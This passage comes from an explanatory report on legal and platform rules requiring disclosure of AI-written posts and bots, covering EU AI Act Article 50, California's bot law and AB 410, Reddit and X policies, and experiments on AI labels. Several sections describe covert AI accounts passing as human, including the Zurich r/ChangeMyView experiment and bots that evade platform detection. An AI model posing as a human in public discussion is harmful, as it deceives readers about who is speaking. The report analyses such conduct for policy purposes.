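All three duties therefore apply in December 2026. The EU did delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include some systems used in education, employment and border control. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 moved those rules to December 2, 2027. For Article 50, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes only one grace period, which gave generative systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. The Commission had proposed waiting until February 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the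 EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

EU law doesn't require providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI if this is obvious. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

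The duty to label text is broad. Under the guidelines, text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, and it informs the public if it communicates knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, health, consumer safety and the environment. A reply that says only "Same here" would not qualify, but a public comment on a new housing law easily could.

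Deployers can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to examine the substance, including the facts, not just the spelling. If an AI makes substantial changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

### Three examples

Suppose a political consultancy runs a covert Reddit account that automatically posts AI-written replies about rent control. The guidelines list AI bots on social networks among the systems that have to identify themselves. If the consultancy built the bot, it is probably the provider and has to make the bot disclose that it is an AI. As the deployer, it also has to label the replies. It can't avoid disclosure just by having an employee who could step in, because the guidelines exempt only replies that people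 have properly reviewed and sent themselves. The definition of a provider may leave a gap, because it refers to systems put into service under the provider's "own name or trademark", and a covert operator uses neither.

The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView ended before Article 50 applied. A similar experiment today might be exempt from it because the AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. In the guidelines' example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human don't have to reveal the AI. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply, so the exemption would not have resolved the moderators' complaints about consent and profiling.

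Someone who tags an AI assistant such as Grok normally knows that it is an AI, but the original poster, who may not have asked for a reply, might not. The provider's duty to disclose this applies to each new person who interacts with the system, and knowing that chatbots exist does not make it obvious that a particular account is one. A visible AI label on Grok's replies would therefore be safer for xAI than relying on people to recognize the name.

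People who only read the exchange are not interacting with Grok, so the duty to label published text matters more for them. The guidelines exempt a news summary that only the user who requested it can see. But Grok's replies in threads are public, and they usually appear too quickly for anyone to review them before they are posted. A reply about an election or a vaccine may therefore need a label. The duty would presumably fall on the company that runs the account, since a private user who tags Grok for personal reasons is not a deployer.

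The third example is a person who has ChatGPT draft a comment about vaccines and posts it under their own account. If they do this in a personal capacity, Article 50 does not require them to disclose that AI drafted the comment. Readers are interacting with a person rather than directly with an AI, and the law exempts personal use from deployers' duties.

If the commenter is instead a freelancer working for a campaign, the comment needs a label unless it meets the conditions for editorial review and responsibility. Under the guidelines, the name and contact details of whoever holds that responsibility should be easy to find, so an anonymous paid commenter would probably not qualify for this exception even after checking every fact.

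The company behind a writing tool may have to mark the tool's output, unless the tool only does standard editing or leaves the meaning substantially unchanged. Röttger and colleagues found that AI rewriting made writers seem more extreme and more confident than they did in their own words, which makes that exemption harder to apply. Even when the mark is required, it is meant for software, and people reading a thread would not see it.

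### California's bot law

California has had a narrower disclosure law since July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated online account where all or almost all posts are "not the result of a person" (Akin Gump, *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, 2019). The law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the operator also intends to deceive them about the content in order to sell something or influence a vote (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable.

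Most AI participants in online discussions would fall outside that law. A covert account that argues about parenting or religion isn't selling anything or seeking votes. A person who occasionally posts an AI-drafted comment doesn't have an automated account. Grok posts under its own name, and the law exempts companies that provide online platforms.

The law's provisions for enforcement also look weak. Perkins Coie (2019), a law firm, explains that private citizens can't sue under the law, though the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation. ABTL (2019), a lawyers' association, cites an official estimate that investigations and prosecutions would cost the state tens of thousands of dollars, which would pay for less than one full-time attorney a year.

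AB 410, a 2025 California bill, would have required bots to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. It would have covered bots on any subject if a reasonable person could mistake them for a human. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 410* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring even harmless bots to identify themselves would violate the constitutional right to free speech. The committee replied that the bill left bots free to discuss anything, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules. It also argued that text generated without human oversight is only loosely connected to any person's speech.

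According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the California Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee shelved it on August 29, 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* that California has since barred large companies from presenting their customer service chatbots as human, starting in January 2027. That rule does not cover forum comments.

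### Platform and subreddit rules

Reddit requires users to follow each community's rules, so a subreddit can decide whether to allow AI text. r/ChangeMyView forbids bots and undisclosed AI text. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* reports that r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience have gone further and banned AI submissions. X's developer policy has required people who run automated accounts to state what the account is and who is responsible for it, but such a policy doesn't cover someone who pastes in AI text by hand.

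Platforms enforce such rules unevenly. Reddit quickly hid most of the Zurich researchers' accounts but missed the rest, and it was much slower to act in the later experiment with awards. The California committee also cites a 2024 study by Radivojevic and colleagues, in which bots built on models like ChatGPT could easily open accounts that platforms neither detected nor removed. These cases show that covert accounts can survive, but researchers ran all of the accounts, so the cases don't show what share platforms catch outside research.

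Moderators have few reliable tools for detecting AI text, and strict enforcement can hurt people who write their own posts. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* describes users' complaints that moderators had wrongly deleted their answers under AI policies, as well as a 2023 moderators' strike over unclear rules. The researchers, who surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11, suspect that the most active members favor stricter rules and labels, while less active ones would let AI and human contributions compete.

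### What labels achieve

People who support AI labels may want them to show readers which text is AI-written, make AI text persuade fewer people, or reduce the amount of AI text in discussions. The evidence that labels work is best for the first goal and weak for the other two.

Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Participants read AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, a label saying that a human policy expert wrote it, or no label.

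The messages shifted participants' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether they intended to share them. Of those who received a label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the lack of effect.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 534 people saw each version, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference of about 0.17. The wording may also have mattered, because "expert AI model" suggests competence, while a plain "AI-generated" label might suggest careless mass production. Participants also read the messages in a survey, where they had no reason to scroll past them.

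Other experiments mostly had similar results. Fact-checks labeled as involving AI still helped people, Community Notes raters preferred labeled AI notes to human ones, and ArgumentBot's AI label made no significant difference. More specific information can have a larger effect. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, and a chatbot was less persuasive when people were warned that it favored the other party. A platform that wants readers to be more skeptical would probably do better to disclose who is behind an account and what they want than to say only that AI wrote the text.

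The result of Gallegos and colleagues is encouraging for honesty. Participants understood and believed the label, then judged the argument much as they would have judged a human expert's. Someone who learns that AI wrote a sound argument has no obvious reason to reject it. Knowing that AI wrote a comment can matter more when the comment depends on experience. A reader who learns that AI wrote a trauma counsellor's story knows that the counsellor does not exist. The experiment used policy messages and did not test that kind of claim.

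Labels may also affect whether people engage with a post. In a study of TikTok, AI labels reduced engagement. This is consistent with the survey experiment, because people can find an argument convincing without liking or sharing it, and they can't be persuaded by a labeled video they scroll past. Labels may also affect videos differently from text, but Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn study doesn't settle this because it did not test labels.

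Lower engagement could lead people to post less AI content or to leave off the label. Their choice probably depends on the chance of being caught. Neither experiment measured how much AI content people later posted, so the claim that labels reduce it remains untested. A community that wants less AI text can ban it, as r/AskHistorians did, but AI text is just as hard to detect under a ban.

### Would covert operators simply ignore the rules?

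Many operators would ignore a labeling rule. An operator who relies on passing as human gains nothing from a label, and could even benefit when others label honestly. Suppose AI writes 20 of the 100 comments in a thread, and 15 of those 20 are labeled. Only five of the 85 unlabeled comments, or about 6%, then come from AI. Readers would be right to trust an unlabeled comment more than they would if nothing were labeled, and the five covert comments would benefit from that trust.

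The California committee concedes that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots, but argues that disclosure by everyone else would make people more alert. That is plausible, but alertness can also cause errors. Members of r/RealOrAI became more likely to mistake real items for AI without clearly getting better at spotting AI ones.

Many AI participants belong to companies that can't easily hide. Disclosure rules bind xAI, the makers of writing tools and any consultancy that regulators can trace. Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Platforms must comply when they run their own bots. When they only host other people's AI text, the European Commission's guidelines encourage them to preserve labels, but the Act does not make them responsible for missing ones. Action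 against covert accounts therefore depends largely on other laws and the platforms' own rules.

A broad disclosure rule also makes a case easier to prove once someone has found the operator. In California, the authorities would have to show that a covert bot lied about a product or tried to swing an election, but under Article 50 they don't. They still have to find the bot, and the moderators of r/ChangeMyView learned of the Zurich accounts only because the researchers told them.
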